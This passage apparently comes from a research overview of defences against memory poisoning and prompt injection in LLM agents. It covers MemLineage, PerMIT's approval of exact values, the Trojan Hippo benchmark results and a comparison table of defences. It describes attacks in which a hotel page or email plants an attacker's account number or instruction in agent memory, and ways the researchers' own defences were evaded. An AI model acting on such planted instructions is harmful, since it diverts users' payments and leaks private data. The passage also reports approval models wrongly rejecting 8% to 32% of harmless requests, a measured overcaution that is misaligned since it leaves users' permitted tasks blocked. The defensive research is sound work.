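The script fixed every step, so these results show how the mechanisms differ, not how often real attacks would work. Tests with live models were small. With no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tests with an agent they had set up to trust instructions in tool results. The attack succeeded in all six with signatures alone and in none with MemLineage.

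Refusing a payment leaves the user's task unfinished. In the banking tests, agents finished two of the six tasks when the gate only refused payments, the same number as with no defence. They finished four when the gate could replace the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill. The test supplied the correct details, so a real company would need its own reliable source for them.

Saving a note took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took under 0.1. These times leave out the optional second model, which adds a call each time the agent saves a note.

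Ouyang and Hou also tried to defeat their own system in three ways: leaving a source unrecorded, keeping a source's weight below the threshold, and passing a claim through several rewritings. All three worked under the default settings and failed under strict ones. But the strictest setting also blocked an email instruction that the user had saved directly, because it had no recorded source. Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports that an attack designed to give untrusted notes false authority defeated this general class of defence.

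### Approval of exact values

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a design in which the model that plans and uses tools can't read outside text until a person or another model approves it. Until then, the planning model receives only a handle, an identifier that reveals nothing about the text it stands for. A separate model reads the untrusted memory but can't use tools. This design avoids having to estimate how much a source influenced a note.

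Ana's deposit would go through these steps:

1. The agent opens the hotel's page. The software stores the page as untrusted, and the planning model receives only an acknowledgement.
2. A week later, Ana asks for the payment. The reading model finds the stranger's account number, and the planning model receives a handle for it.
3. The planning model calls the payment tool with the handle. The software pauses the call and shows Ana the exact number, where it came from and what she originally asked for.
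4. If Ana rejects the number, the payment doesn't happen. If she accepts it, the software pays that account and saves an approved copy of the number.

Jiang and colleagues prove two results about this design. The first, called action integrity, is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool. The stranger's account number therefore can't reach the payment tool without Ana's approval.

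The other result, reasoning integrity, concerns two runs of the agent with the same typed requests, random choices and order of events, but different text on the hotel's page. If the system displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves the same way in both. Outside text can therefore influence the agent only if it also changes the record of what the system displayed and what the user or verifier decided.

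Both results assume that the labels give the true source, that stored text never changes and that the display is accurate. Action integrity also assumes that anyone who accepts a value intends the agent to use it with that tool. This assumption fails if a user clicks "yes" without reading, or if a model approving values on the user's behalf makes a mistake. Neither result shows that approved text is true.

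The researchers checked the main proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The check covers the design for a single user, but not shared memory or the full handling of batches. It also applies to a mathematical model of the software, which the real code may not match. The researchers found such a mismatch in another defence, which should have stopped an agent from sending email after it read untrusted text. One search function failed to update the record that the defence relied on, and two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two configurations.

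PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a malicious email plants an instruction in memory, meant to make the agent send private information to the attacker in a later session. The table compares an ordinary searchable memory with PerMIT when the agent's own model decides what to approve. The usefulness score combines seven abilities and falls to zero if the agent completely loses any of them.

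| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: PerMIT | Usefulness: no defence | Usefulness: PerMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 0% | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 0% | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 99 | 79 |

The benchmark appears to have 20 cases for each configuration, so a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. PerMIT also searches memory differently, which may explain why three of the models became more useful.

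When the researchers made the gate approve everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded. The reading model sometimes returned clean text or refused the attack before anyone had to decide. The trial is therefore better evidence that the whole system works than that whoever approves the values judges them well.

The models also rejected harmless values. When they checked their own work, they rejected 9% to 14% of ordinary requests for approval, and two smaller models rejected 8% to 32%. The gate asked for approval about once per task. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how long people take to decide, or how carefully they read after many requests.

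Approvals in PerMIT are also broad. After Ana approves an account number for the payment tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool for another amount or purpose without asking. According to Jiang and colleagues, Louck's design instead requires a single-use approval for each important action. Louck reports no successful attacks and no measured loss of usefulness. Louck's design still lets untrusted notes influence ordinary answers, so a false note could lead the agent to recommend the wrong hotel.

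### What each defence stops

The table assumes that each defence works as intended and that the attacker has no keys, except in the last row. "Rollback protection" means an outside ledger like ElephantAgent's. "Provenance labels" means signed labels with a check before sensitive actions. "Human confirmation" means a person sees the exact action before it happens.

| Attack | MAC | Hash chain | Rollback protection | Read-only store | Provenance labels | Human confirmation |
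|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in storage | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops edits by the agent only | Stops | Partly |
| Edit in transit | Stops if the receiver checks | Stops if the receiver checks | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Replay | No | Stops, with sequence numbers | Stops for protected state | No | No | Stops if each approval works once |
| Rollback | No | Stops if the latest hash is elsewhere | Stops | No | No | Partly |
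| Induced write | No | No | No, but helps recovery | Stops | Stops sensitive use if the source is known | Stops if the person notices |
| Misuse by the key holder | No | No, but may leave a record | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Receivers often don't check, and the proposed signatures on relayed tool calls would help only if vendors adopted them. Provenance labels can help even if a relay changes the model's answer. Under PerMIT's rules, for instance, the agent still can't pay an account number that Ana hasn't typed or approved.

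Human confirmation only partly protects against edits and rollbacks because the person may not know what the correct state was. Ana might recognise a strange bank account, but she probably wouldn't notice that the agent had restored last month's rules about which reviewer to use.

No column stops every attack. A company whose agent makes payments might combine an outside ledger, provenance labels and confirmation of new payees.

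### Keys, corrections and lost learning

All the cryptographic defences depend on who controls the keys. In *SMSR* a server holds them, and in MemLineage the host computer can hold them for both the user and the agent. An intruder who takes over that computer may be able to get a false note signed without seeing the key.

ElephantAgent keeps the ledger's key inside trusted hardware, where the machine's operator can't read it. The customer must still trust the hardware's maker and the software that runs inside it. Forough and colleagues note that outside tools and storage are still outside the protected area, and that no widely established system yet covers an agent from end to end. Attestation can confirm that the right program saved the deposit note, but not that the account number was correct.

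**User corrections.** If Ana opened her agent's memory file and deleted the false account number, a strict integrity check might treat her edit as an attack and block it. ElephantAgent allows such changes if the user approves the exact old and new text. In its coding trials, the agent followed an approved change to a project's instructions. But the approval has to come through a channel that malware can't use, or a program on Ana's computer could approve its own edits.

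MemLineage records a deletion by adding a marker to its log, so nobody can hide that a note once existed. In PerMIT, the user can delete a note or type a new one. Typed text counts as trusted but pasted text doesn't, because people often copy from emails and websites. If Ana pastes the hotel's real account number into the chat, she must still approve it before the agent can use it for a payment.

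Restricting what an agent can save also limits what it can learn. One defence in the Trojan Hippo tests stopped agents from saving anything after they read untrusted material. With GPT-5.4 and a searchable memory, the average score across the seven abilities fell from 99 to 67, and at least one ability disappeared completely. In MemLineage's scripted tests, a defence that withheld memories altogether blocked all three attacks but failed all four harmless tasks.

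Jiang and colleagues measured a milder loss in performance from filtering in a system where up to 90 agents shared what they had learned about telephone support. A note needed ten approvals before other agents could use it freely. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents scored 0.65 without shared notes, 0.80 with approved notes and 0.88 with unfiltered ones. With Kimi K2.5, the scores were 0.79, 0.89 and 0.90. The sets of notes differed, and each came from a single run, so the exact gaps between scores are uncertain.

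The researchers submitted 12 malicious notes, and none received enough approvals, but they didn't run the same attack on the unfiltered system. The results are therefore better evidence of how much requiring approvals reduced usefulness than of how much it improved safety. A travel company might accept a less useful agent in order to require approval for bank account numbers, and still let the agent learn seat preferences without asking.
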